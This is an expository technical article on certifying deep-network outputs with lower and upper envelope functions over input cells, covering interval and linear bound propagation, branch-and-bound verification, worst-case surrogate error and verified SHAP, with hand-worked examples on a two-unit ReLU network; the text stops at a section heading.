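# Bounding a deep network's outputs with a simple linear or decision-tree model

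## What is being proposed, and what gap would it fill?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs suit the task. The network takes an input, such as the fields of a loan application or the readings of a car's sensors, and returns an output, such as a probability of approval or a steering angle. Anyone who has the weights can compute the output for a single input. Knowing what the network will do for every possible input is much harder, because there are usually infinitely many and the full formula is too large for a person to read.

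One proposed remedy is to bound the network with a simpler model. An engineer divides the possible inputs into pieces and computes two simple functions for each piece, one that never rises above the network's output there and one that never falls below it. The network still produces the outputs, and the simple functions guarantee limits on them. The idea draws on research into interpretable models, on network verification, which mathematically proves properties of trained networks, and on runtime safety, which keeps untrusted components within limits while they operate.

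### Networks, linear models and trees

The proposal is easiest to follow for ReLU networks. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies ReLU to the result. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, the whole network is piecewise linear. Its input space splits into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a way to find these pieces exactly along a line segment between any two inputs.

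A network with one input and two hidden units shows the structure in full:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), for x between −1 and 1.

Below x = 0, both units return 0, so the network does too. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first unit is active, and the output is 2x. Above 0.5, the second unit is also active and subtracts 2x − 1, so the output stays at 1.

Suppose that this output controls equipment and must never exceed 1.2. This requirement is a *specification*, and the set of inputs that a guarantee covers is its *domain*, here the interval from −1 to 1. We can see from a graph that the network meets the specification with 0.2 to spare. Nobody can draw the graph for a network with a thousand inputs, so the same conclusion needs a proof.

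The simple models come in a few standard forms. A *linear model* is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. A *decision tree* applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether an applicant's debt payments exceed 52% of income. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a constant output. A *model tree* has the same tests but a linear function in each leaf. Any simple model that stands in for a complex one is called a *surrogate*. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared twelve methods for simplifying random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. They note that trees with constant leaves may need many tests to approximate a complicated function. SLIM, which fits a separate additive model in each leaf, performed best overall on tasks with a numerical output.

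Each input ends up in exactly one leaf, so every tree also *partitions* the input space into *cells*, pieces that cover the space without overlapping. The cells are boxes if each test uses a single feature, and polytopes (regions with flat sides) if the tests use weighted sums of features. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converted neural network controllers into equivalent trees, whose leaves also partition the input space.

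### The envelope

Call the cells P₁, P₂ and so on. An *envelope* consists of a lower function lᵢ and an upper function uᵢ for each cell, such that

lᵢ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ uᵢ(x) for every cell Pᵢ and every x in Pᵢ.

"Every x" includes inputs that nobody has tried. The distance uᵢ(x) − lᵢ(x) is the *gap* at x. A method is *sound* if its bounds always hold, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property in its class. A sound but incomplete method can fail to certify a network that does satisfy the property being checked.

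A second way to write the same guarantee uses one simple function gᵢ for each cell as a surrogate for the network there. Let εᵢ be its *uniform error*, the largest difference between f(x) and gᵢ(x) anywhere in the cell. Then gᵢ − εᵢ and gᵢ + εᵢ form an envelope. Conversely, the midpoint of an envelope is a surrogate whose uniform error is at most half the largest gap between its bounds. This conversion can lose information, because the single number εᵢ has to cover the place in the cell where the envelope is widest.

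Simple functions are used because they make the specification quick to check. A linear function reaches its maximum over a box when each feature is at whichever end of its range makes its term larger, so a thousand features need only a thousand comparisons. Once the envelope exists, checking whether the output can exceed 1.2 takes one such calculation per cell. The hard part is constructing the envelope. One family of methods, linear bound propagation, starts from the network's weights and replaces each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it, a step known as *relaxation*. Another fits the surrogate first and then proves a bound on its error.

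The calculations for the example network can be done by hand. The table lists four surrogates, with the uniform error of each and the maximum of its upper bound g + ε.

| Cells | Surrogate g | Uniform error | Highest upper bound | Proves "at most 1.2"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| [−1, 1] | (2x + 1)/3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | no |
| [−1, 0] and [0, 1] | 0, then x + 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | no |
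| [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] | 0, then 2x, then 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

The uniform error shrinks from row to row, but the two middle envelopes fail to prove the specification, while the crude constant in the first row succeeds. Their sloping lines keep rising after the network has levelled off, so they overshoot at the right-hand edge. All four envelopes are sound, and the two failures don't show that the specification is false. An envelope needs to be tight only where the specification could be violated, so it helps to choose the upper and lower functions separately. On the cell from 0 to 1, for example, the lower function x and the constant upper function 1 are both valid, and together they are enough to prove the specification, even though the gap between them at x = 0 is a full unit.

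### Average error and the worst input

The large literature on surrogates is mostly about explaining models to people. The usual score is *fidelity*, meaning how well the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines it as the mean loss between the surrogate's predictions and the model's over a dataset. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) uses R², which is 1 when the surrogate matches the model on every data point and 0 when it does no better than always predicting the model's mean prediction. Both scores are averages over a finite sample.

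A surrogate can have a small average error and still be far off at some inputs. Adding three ReLU units to the example network can add a narrow tent to its output. The tent rises from zero at x = 0.8 to a height of 1 at x = 0.801 and returns to zero at x = 0.802. The altered network reaches 2 at the tip of the tent, which breaks the specification. The original f, used as a surrogate for the altered network, has an R² of about 0.998 and a mean squared error of about 0.0003 on inputs spread evenly over the domain, but its uniform error is 1. A test on a thousand random inputs would miss the tent more than a third of the time.

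That example is contrived, but milder versions occur in practice. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes a surrogate's overall squared error as an average of its errors in separate regions, weighted by the share of test inputs in each. The overall error can therefore be small even when the error in a region with few test inputs is large. Burger trained a small network to separate two classes of points in the plane, chose 50 inputs where it was almost undecided between them, and fitted a simple logistic model around each. The mean squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 close to the input being explained. Both figures are averages, so without further assumptions about the two functions they don't bound the error at any single point.

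Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, makes the same point for control engineering, where an approximate controller may have to keep a system stable despite its errors. In astrophysics, Janssen, Branca and Buck (2026), in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, warn that good average accuracy may not be enough if a surrogate occasionally makes a catastrophic error. Simulations call the chemistry solver at every time step, so errors can build up. Janssen and colleagues would like a way to return to the slow numerical solver whenever the surrogate is untrustworthy. The solver would then be a *fallback*, a simpler or more trusted procedure that takes over when the network's output has no certificate.

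More random testing closes the gap only slowly. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) studied a simulated network that computes with waves in physical hardware, so its error depends on manufacturing tolerances. The amount by which random testing underestimated the worst-case error fell only as 1/√(ln N) with the number of samples N, so going from a thousand samples to a million shrinks it by a factor of about 1.4. The study's certified enclosure was tight on small boxes of tolerance values but vacuous on the full box. This is a large part of the case for dividing the domain into cells, since a bound that is useless over the whole domain may be informative over a small piece of it.

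*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes surrogates that must agree with the original model only on a finite set of instances, as most methods require, from "faithful" surrogates, which must equal it everywhere in the domain of interest. Checking exact equality is easy for two decision trees, which can be compared leaf by leaf, but deciding whether one tree equals a given ensemble of trees is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general algorithm for it is known. An envelope falls between the two kinds of surrogate. Like a faithful surrogate, it provides a guarantee for every input, but it allows an error of known size.

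None of these measures tests whether the network is right. In experiments reported in *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched a network's outputs in several settings but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. A uniform bound has the same limitation, because it only guarantees that the surrogate's outputs are close to the network's, and if the network is wrong, the surrogate can be wrong too.

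### Maximum deviation from a trusted model

In 2022 a group at IBM Research gave the worst case a central place in safety assessment. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that a predictive model does harm chiefly through grossly unexpected outputs, on inputs that its training data represented poorly. To look for such outputs they compare two models. The *assessed model* f is the one under examination. The *reference model* f₀ represents expected behaviour and counts as safe, perhaps because experts have used it for decades, as with some credit and medical scores, or because a regulator has approved it. The comparison runs over a *certification set* C, which should contain every input the model might conceivably meet, including improbable ones such as a human body temperature of 27°C. The quantity of interest is the *maximum deviation*,

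max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x)),

where D measures how far apart two outputs are.

The maximum deviation between two decision trees can be calculated exactly. Each tree is constant on each of its leaves, so the deviation can change only when the input moves to a different pair of leaves. We can therefore list the pairs that overlap somewhere in C, compare their two constants, and keep the largest difference. For example, if a tree T returns 0 below x = 0.25 and 1 from there on, and a reference T₀ makes the same jump at x = 0.5, then three of the four pairs of leaves overlap. Their differences are 0, 1 and 0, so the maximum deviation is 1, and it occurs for x between 0.25 and 0.5. With L leaves in one tree and L₀ in the other, this takes at most L × L₀ comparisons. Wei and colleagues also found exact methods for linear and additive models, and upper and lower bounds for ensembles of trees.

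The main case study used US mortgage applications from 2018. The reference was a decision tree with eight leaves, which experts in the scenario had judged sensible and safe. The assessed model was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The deviation was the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities of approval. The new model's probability exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants who had debts above 52% of income and had asked for preapproval. The tree treated the debts as a reason for refusal, while the new model gave a large weight to the preapproval request. An expert might well side with the tree there. The largest deviations in the other direction were all in one leaf, where the tree gave every applicant a probability of 0.652. The new model gave lower probabilities to applicants in that leaf with low incomes, heavy debts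 and loans that were large relative to the property's value. An expert might conclude that the tree was too coarse and that the new model was right to vary its predictions.

A large deviation may therefore be legitimate. Wei and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate and advise against using it as another score for choosing between models. They also found that the maximum deviation for logistic regression and additive models was larger when the certification set included regions around the test points than when it held only the test points. For the decision trees and forests on the mortgage data, the maximum deviation was the same in both cases.

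One part of their analysis comes very close to an envelope. They fitted a reference tree, this time to census data on income, and plotted the smallest and largest outputs of a logistic regression and of an additive model in each leaf. These are constant lower and upper bounds on each cell of a partition. But both models were simple enough to optimise exactly, unlike deep networks. Methods for verifying networks existed, as the paper acknowledged, but they considered one model at a time, in effect comparing it with a constant, and had mostly been evaluated within small neighbourhoods of individual inputs.

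For networks Wei and colleagues sketched an indirect route. Suppose that a simple proxy g stands between the network f and the reference f₀. If D obeys the triangle inequality, as the absolute difference does, then

max D(f, f₀) ≤ max D(f, g) + max D(g, f₀),

with every maximum over the same set C. When g and f₀ are both trees, the last term is the leaf-by-leaf comparison. The example network shows how this works and what it costs. The tree T is never more than 0.5 away from f, and it deviates from T₀ by at most 1, so f deviates from T₀ by at most 1.5. The true figure is 1, which f approaches just below x = 0.5. The simple proxy has carried the safety assessment, at the price of a looser answer.

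The route depends on the middle term, max D(f, g), which is the surrogate's uniform error; an average error cannot replace it. Wei and colleagues wrote that they knew of no post hoc explanation method (one that explains a model after training) that guaranteed a bound on this term. An envelope would fill that gap. Wei and colleagues also cautioned that the middle term might in general be no easier to compute than the maximum deviation itself. That caution still applies, but the middle term does not involve f₀, so an engineer who has computed it once can reuse it for any number of reference models and specifications, as long as the network and the domain stay the same. Whether the first computation is feasible depends on the network.

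Since then, uniform bounds have appeared in work not aimed at explaining models. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) bounds the worst-case error between a network and a piecewise linear approximation of it. Bemporad derives upper and lower error bounds for fitted surrogates that hold over an entire input set.

### Permitted behaviour and actual behaviour

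In control engineering, "safety envelope" already has a different meaning, the behaviour that a system is permitted. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) uses the example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars. A car may follow any driving policy, including one learned by a network, provided that it keeps within limits on its position and speed relative to other cars. For instance, it must stay far enough behind the car in front to stop even if that car brakes as hard as is physically feasible. If all the cars obey the rules, they provably never collide.

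Such a proof needs a good model of the surroundings. Physics provides one for cars, but few other fields have a model as good. Financial markets instead use circuit breakers, which limit how far a price may move. These limits are based on rules of thumb and give much weaker assurance. Manheim proposed something in between, a "dynamic" envelope with limits that automated monitors and human overseers adjust as conditions change. People could then supervise a fast system without approving each decision, and the overseer could be a regulator or an industry consortium. Manheim presented the idea as a stopgap that is safer than unrestricted deployment but not provably safe.

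All of these envelopes restrict a system from outside, and they work whether or not anyone understands what is inside it. The proposed envelope instead describes the behaviour a network can produce, given its weights, without restricting it. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (2020) is an early example from control theory. It divided the input set of a network with two inputs, 50 hidden units and two outputs into about 280 cells. Within two seconds, its method produced an estimate of the set of possible outputs that was only 1.8% larger in area than the true set.

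The network is safe if the computed envelope lies inside the permitted one. In the example, the limit is 1.2 and the actual outputs run from 0 to 1. The constant upper bound of 1 is below the limit, so the network meets its specification on the whole domain. If the limit varies with the situation, as it does for a car in traffic, the engineer compares the upper function with the limit in each cell. If the upper function crosses the limit, the network may be at fault, as with the version that has a tent, or the bound may be too loose, as with the sloping lines in the table. Smaller cells or tighter functions may show which is the case, and until they do, a fallback can take over in the affected cells. A violation is certain only if the lower function also exceeds the limit somewhere.

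The calculation takes the limit of 1.2 as given, but someone has to choose it, and a network can provably stay within a badly chosen limit. Braking distances help to set the limit for a car, but there is no comparable physics for a mortgage model, so the choice depends on the kind of expert judgement that Wei and colleagues wanted their large deviations to prompt.

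## How can bounds be derived from the network's weights?

Two methods bound a network's output over a whole cell directly from its weights. Interval propagation tracks a range of numbers for each unit. Linear bound propagation instead tracks a pair of linear functions, and the pair at the output forms an envelope.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation starts with the range of each input over the cell. From these it computes a range for every unit in the first layer, then for every unit in the next layer, and so on to the output. Suppose that the values entering a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, and that the layer has a weight matrix W and constants b. The weighted sums then have midpoints and half-widths

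μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the two ends of the new range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice, according to Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

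The example network has two hidden units, A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(2x − 1), and its output is f = 2A − B. Over the single cell [−1, 1], x runs from −1 to 1 and 2x − 1 runs from −3 to 1, so A and B both lie between 0 and 1. From these bounds alone, 2A − B can be at most 2·1 − 0 = 2 and at least 2·0 − 1 = −1. The range [−1, 2] is sound, but it is three times as wide as the true range [0, 1] and too wide to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2.

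The slack arises because the calculation uses a separate range for each of A and B, as if they could vary independently. A equals 1 only at x = 1, where B also equals 1, so no input gives A = 1 and B = 0.

Interval bounds can remain loose on smaller cells. On [0.5, 1], f = 2x − (2x − 1) = 1, but intervals give a range from 0 to 2 because they bound the two terms before the x's can cancel. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) analyses this effect in networks without ReLUs. The exact half-width uses the absolute value of the product of the weight matrices, whereas layer-by-layer propagation uses the product of their absolute values. In our case the product is 2·1 − 1·2 = 0, so the exact half-width is 0. The absolute values give 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, which, multiplied by the cell's half-width of 0.25, gives a half-width of 1. Within [0.5, 1], a cell of width w gets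 an upper bound of 1 + 2w, so proving the limit of 1.2 there requires cells no wider than 0.1.

Intervals are often loose on ordinary networks, so Gowal and colleagues trained networks on which they are tight. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, letting every pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were unable to prove correct classification for 8.05% of test images, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method. However, training for tight intervals is little help in bounding a network that already exists.

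### Linear bound propagation

Two similar methods track how each unit depends on the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. Most leading verifiers build on one or the other.

Both begin by finding, for every ReLU, numbers l and u between which its input z must lie. If u ≤ 0, the unit returns 0 throughout the cell. If l ≥ 0, it returns z. In either case the unit is already linear and needs no relaxation. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is *unstable*: its graph has a bend somewhere inside the range. Two straight lines then enclose it:

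αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph lies on or below it. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin. It is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. These are the values ReLU returns, so the lower line is valid for every α in the range.

Next, we work backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs. To get an upper bound, we replace each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its lower line. For a lower bound, we do the opposite. This gives a linear function of the values z in that layer. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the ReLUs one layer earlier, so we substitute, collect terms and repeat until only the inputs are left. We compute l and u for the deeper layers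 in the same way, treating each hidden unit as the output.

For the example on [−1, 1], the input of A runs from −1 to 1 and the input of B from −3 to 1. With a lower slope of 1 for A and 0 for B, the enclosing lines are

x ≤ A ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and 0 ≤ B ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.

Since f = 2A − B, the upper bound uses A's upper line and B's lower line, and the lower bound uses the other two:

f(x) ≤ 2(0.5x + 0.5) − 0 = x + 1,

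f(x) ≥ 2x − (0.5x + 0.5) = 1.5x − 0.5.

The gap between these functions is 1.5 − 0.5x, which is largest at x = −1, where it equals 2. On a cell this wide, the upper function rises to 2, which is no better than the interval bound, and the lower function falls to −2, which is worse. The functions give tighter bounds than the interval method once we split the cell.

| Cell | Intervals | Linear propagation | Largest gap between the linear functions |
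|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −1 to 2 | 1.5x − 0.5 ≤ f(x) ≤ x + 1 | 2 |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | f(x) = 0 | 0 |
| [0, 1] | −1 to 2 | x ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 | 1 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0 to 1 | f(x) = 2x | 0 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0 to 2 | f(x) = 1 | 0 |

After a cut at 0, both units are stable on the left, so the envelope is exact there. On the right, A is always active and equals x, while the input of B runs from −1 to 1. With a lower slope of 1, B lies between 2x − 1 and x. Hence f is at most 2x − (2x − 1) = 1 and at least 2x − x = x. The terms in x cancel this time because the method keeps them symbolic until it adds them. These bounds match the envelope given earlier for this cell, which proves the limit of 1.2. A further cut at 0.5 leaves no unstable units and makes the whole envelope exact. The result is a model tree with three leaves.

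Terms can also cancel across layers. Singh and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs, both between −1 and 1, and two hidden layers. One unit in the second layer adds two ReLUs from the first. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so interval bounds only show that the sum is at most 4. The linear upper bounds for the ReLUs are 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. When these are added, the x₂ terms cancel, leaving x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

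The method uses a single lower line for each unstable ReLU, although both 0 and z are valid. Keeping both would be tighter, but a sum of p unstable ReLUs with positive weights would then have 2^p possible lower bounds. With one line per side, the running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width, and Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. Their method also covers smooth units such as tanh, using tangents and chords as the enclosing lines, although no finite number of lines can describe the envelope of these units exactly. All of these formulas assume exact arithmetic, so rounding errors need separate treatment.

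### Choosing the lower slope

CROWN's rule sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU's graph. DeepPoly's rule is the same except when u and |l| are equal, where it picks 0. They are equal for unit B on the cell [0, 1], so the choice of rule decides whether the proof succeeds. CROWN's slope of 1 gives f(x) ≤ 1, as above, but DeepPoly's slope of 0 gives f(x) ≤ 2x, which reaches 2 and is too loose to prove the limit.

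The area between the lines that bound one ReLU is evidently a poor guide to how tight the bound on the network's output will be. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) points out that no lower line with a slope between 0 and 1 is tighter than another everywhere, because each is closer to the graph on one side of the origin and further away on the other. The best choice depends on what the rest of the network does with the unit's output.

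We can see this by keeping the slope for A as a variable α on the cell [−1, 1]. The lower bound becomes f(x) ≥ (2α − 0.5)x − 0.5, and the upper bound is still x + 1.

| Slope α for A | Lower function | Its minimum | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5x − 0.5 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | x − 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5x − 0.5 | −2 | 2 |

A slope of 0.25 is better for proving that the output never falls below some level, while 0.75 gives a closer envelope, even though its minimum is three times as low. The average gap is 1.5 for every slope. Verifiers optimise the extreme value because it determines whether a specification holds, so the slopes they find may not give the best envelope.

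Gradient methods can search for good slopes because the bound varies smoothly enough with the slopes. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a search that stops early or gets stuck at a poor solution still returns a valid bound. Lyu and colleagues optimised the enclosing lines separately for each unit and measured how large a change to the input they could certify as harmless. On ReLU networks for MNIST, this certified radius grew by 5% to 35%, with the largest gains in networks of 20 layers. Networks with 2,048 units per layer, trained on small colour photographs, gained less, and in one case the radius shrank by 0.6%.

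Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, adjusted all the slopes together on a graphics processor, a method now called α-CROWN. The main alternative was linear programming, which finds the best bound that a fixed set of enclosing lines allows. When l and u are fixed, α-CROWN's bound can't be tighter than that one. But the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers. Better slopes narrow the ranges from l to u, which brings the enclosing lines closer to the ReLUs, so the final bound can be tighter than the one from linear programming.

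Optimising the slopes cannot prove the specification on the uncut cell. If β is the lower slope for B, the upper bound on [−1, 1] is (1 − 2β)x + 1 + β. Its maximum is smallest at β = 0.5, where the bound is the constant 1.5. That improves on 2 but is still above 1.2.

### Classifiers need bounds on differences

A classifier outputs a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Bounding each score separately and checking whether the ranges overlap can fail badly, for the same reason that intervals fail.

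Singh and colleagues use a small network with two output scores, one for each class. Linear propagation bounds the first score between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. From these ranges alone, the first score minus the second could be anywhere from −1 to 5.5, so the second class might sometimes win. But the first score is P + Q + 1 and the second is Q, where P and Q are outputs of hidden ReLUs, so the difference is P + 1, and P is never negative. Singh and colleagues bound this difference directly and get a range from 1 to 4, which proves that the first class wins at every input in the domain.

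In practice the verifier adds a final layer that subtracts each other class's score from the predicted class's score. If there are three classes and the first is predicted, this layer has the weights (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Gowal and colleagues merge it with the network's own last layer, which tightens interval bounds as well. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* notes that if we knew the exact range of every difference, we could always decide whether the predicted class can change. Exact ranges for the separate scores would not be enough.

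For each cell, an envelope for a k-class classifier should therefore contain k − 1 linear lower bounds, one on the predicted class's lead over each other class. If all of these bounds are positive throughout the cell, the network predicts that class everywhere in it, and the cell becomes a leaf of an ordinary decision tree, with a label guaranteed to match the network's.

### Branch and bound

Cutting the example at 0 and 0.5 was easy because we knew where the bends were. Verifiers automate the search for useful cuts with a procedure called *branch and bound*. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole domain and stops if the bound proves the specification. If the bound doesn't prove it, and the verifier hasn't found an input that violates the specification, it splits the domain into parts and bounds the output on each. It sets aside the parts where the specification is proved and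 splits the others again. Once the specification is proved on every part, it is proved on the whole domain.

Two common methods are input splitting and ReLU splitting. Input splitting cuts the range of one feature at a time, so the parts are boxes and the sequence of cuts is a decision tree. ReLU splitting separates the inputs that make a certain hidden unit active from those that don't. In the example the two coincide, since A switches on at 0 and B at 0.5. In a deep network, the boundary between active and inactive can bend and depend on many features at once, so the resulting cells don't correspond to simple tests on the inputs. Running the network and noting which units are active is still an easy way to find the cell that contains a given input. Verifiers for image networks usually split ReLUs, because the computation needed for input splitting can grow exponentially with the number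 of input features.

Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with ReLU splitting is incomplete when it uses plain bound propagation, because propagation can miss that a case is impossible. Suppose that a verifier splits both units of the example and considers the case in which A is inactive and B is active. No input fits this case, because x would have to be below 0 and above 0.5. Plain bound propagation sets A to 0 and B to 2x − 1 but drops the conditions on x, so it bounds 1 − 2x over the whole of [−1, 1]. The maximum is 3, so the proof fails, and the verifier has no units left to split. Linear programming keeps the conditions and would detect the contradiction, but it is slow, so Xu and colleagues' verifier uses it only when the quick bounds stop making progress.

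In tests by Xu and colleagues on the deepest of three image classifiers, the combination took an average of 82 seconds per property, compared with 1,846 seconds for the best earlier verifier based on linear programming. The share of properties still undecided after an hour fell from 18.4% to 1.6%.

### The linear functions left over from a proof

For each part of the domain, such a verifier computes linear functions that bound the output there. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) observe that existing verifiers that split the input typically use these functions only to decide whether to split a part again. Saving the functions, along with the part of the domain each one covers, would give an envelope with no extra computation.

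It would be one-sided, though, because a proof that the output stays below a limit needs only upper functions. The lower ones take a second run. The verifier also stops splitting as soon as the specification holds. In the example it would stop after the cut at 0, leaving a gap of up to 1 on the right-hand cell. A verifier meant to produce envelopes could instead keep splitting until the gap is below a chosen tolerance in every cell. This is easy to check on a box, because the difference between two linear functions is linear. With a tolerance of 0.5, the example would need another cut between 0 and 1. It is harder to determine how many cells a realistic network would require.

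Zhou and colleagues use the leftover functions in the proof. An upper function that fails to prove the specification over a whole cell may still prove it on part of the cell, and the verifier can remove that part. In the example, the first upper function on [−1, 1] is x + 1. It is at most 1.2 wherever x ≤ 0.2, so only the inputs from 0.2 to 1 remain to be checked. On those inputs, A is always active, the input of B runs from −0.6 to 1, and CROWN's rule gives f(x) ≤ 1. This proves the specification after two rounds of bounding, without any splits.

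Clip-and-Verify does this in two ways. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the cell to the smallest box that contains the unproved inputs, which takes one short formula per feature when there is a single linear condition. *Complete clipping* keeps the slanted boundary and uses it to tighten the bounds l and u on hidden units. For one linear condition, this means maximising a piecewise-linear function of one variable, which the verifier can do exactly by sorting the points where the pieces meet. Zhou and colleagues compared both methods with α,β-CROWN, the verifier they extended, on three benchmarks that use input splitting. These cover the stability of neural controllers (lsnc), collision avoidance for aircraft (acasxu), and networks used as components of computer systems (nn4sys).

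| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million parts, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million parts, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million parts, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The figures for relaxed clipping come from the variant that clips each half after a split. Comparing the number of parts is better than comparing times, since the times without clipping seem to come from the report of an earlier competition, possibly on other hardware. Complete clipping cut the number of parts by 96% on lsnc, 79% on acasxu and 52% on nn4sys. It does more work on each part, so fewer parts did not always mean less time. On nn4sys, it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping.

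The method also solved problems that the verifier had been unable to solve. For one controller of a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the verifier without clipping had not finished after three days. With complete clipping, it proved stability in about 22 hours, after examining 1.1 billion parts. Saving the linear functions from such a run would yield a valid envelope, but it would not be a simple model. The improvement was smaller on image networks, where the verifier splits ReLUs. In a benchmark based on photographs of 100 kinds of object, the number of proved properties rose from 121 to 131, out of at most 168 that could be true.

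### Bounds as the raw material for explanations

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) applies bounds from branch and bound to SHAP rather than to checking a specification. SHAP is a popular way of dividing a model's output at one input among the features. To measure a feature's contribution, it switches that feature from a background value to its actual value and records how much the output changes. The change depends on which other features already have their actual values, so the SHAP value is a weighted average over all subsets of the others. A set of n features has 2ⁿ subsets, and for neural networks people usually estimate the average from a sample of them.

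Verified SHAP encodes a subset as a list with a 0 or 1 for each feature, then lets every entry take any value between 0 and 1. This turns a collection of subsets into a box, so bound propagation applies. The algorithm splits the collection by fixing whether some feature is in or out, and it bounds the feature's contribution over each part. It then multiplies each bound by the total weight of the subsets in that part and adds up the results. If a part has s features fixed, r of them as "in", its weight is 1/((s + 1)·C(s, r)), where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from s, so the algorithm doesn't need to list the subsets. The sums are guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the SHAP value, and they meet after enough splitting.

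Boetius and colleagues tested Verified SHAP on networks trained on tabular data, with ten inputs per network and a limit of ten minutes. For up to 2²⁰ subsets, a standard program that enumerates them all was faster. Beyond that size the program ran out of memory, while Verified SHAP still found exact values for 2²⁵ subsets, in 316 seconds. It bounded the values to within 1% of the network's output at 2³⁰ subsets, and to within 10% at 2⁶⁰, on a dataset of sonar signals, in 13 seconds. Difficulty depends on more than size, since the method produced no tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features. Yet it found exact values in 34 seconds for an MNIST digit divided into 64 patches (2⁶⁴ subsets), because the output was constant over very large groups of subsets.

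The algorithm computes linear functions but converts them to ranges before summing, which loses some information. Suppose the network is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the input is (1, 1) and the background is (0, 0). Switching on the first feature changes the output by 0 if the second is off and by 1 if it is on. The two cases have equal weight, so the first feature's SHAP value is 0.5. Let m run from 0 (second feature off) to 1 (on). Linear propagation finds that the contribution is exactly m, but converting this to a range gives 0 to 1, and the basic version of the algorithm has to split on the second feature to reach 0.5. Averaging m over the two cases gives 0.5 without a split.

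## Can one fit a simple model first and prove its error afterwards?

One can choose a simple function g first and then prove how far the network's output can be from it. In bound propagation, by contrast, the relaxations determine the linear functions. A proof that the error is at most ε for every input considered guarantees that the network's output lies within the envelope g ± ε. Wei and colleagues found that post hoc explanations lack this guarantee.

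The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Run the network on a sample of inputs from the cell, and fit a line or a tree to the outputs.
2. Ask a solver for an input where the network and the fitted function differ by more than a chosen tolerance.
3. If the solver proves that no such input exists, accept the function, with the tolerance as its error bound. If the solver finds one, add this *counterexample* to the sample and fit again. When refitting stops helping, split the cell or accept a larger error.

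The fitting step can use any method, however unreliable, because the guarantee rests entirely on the solver's proof.

### The loop on the example network

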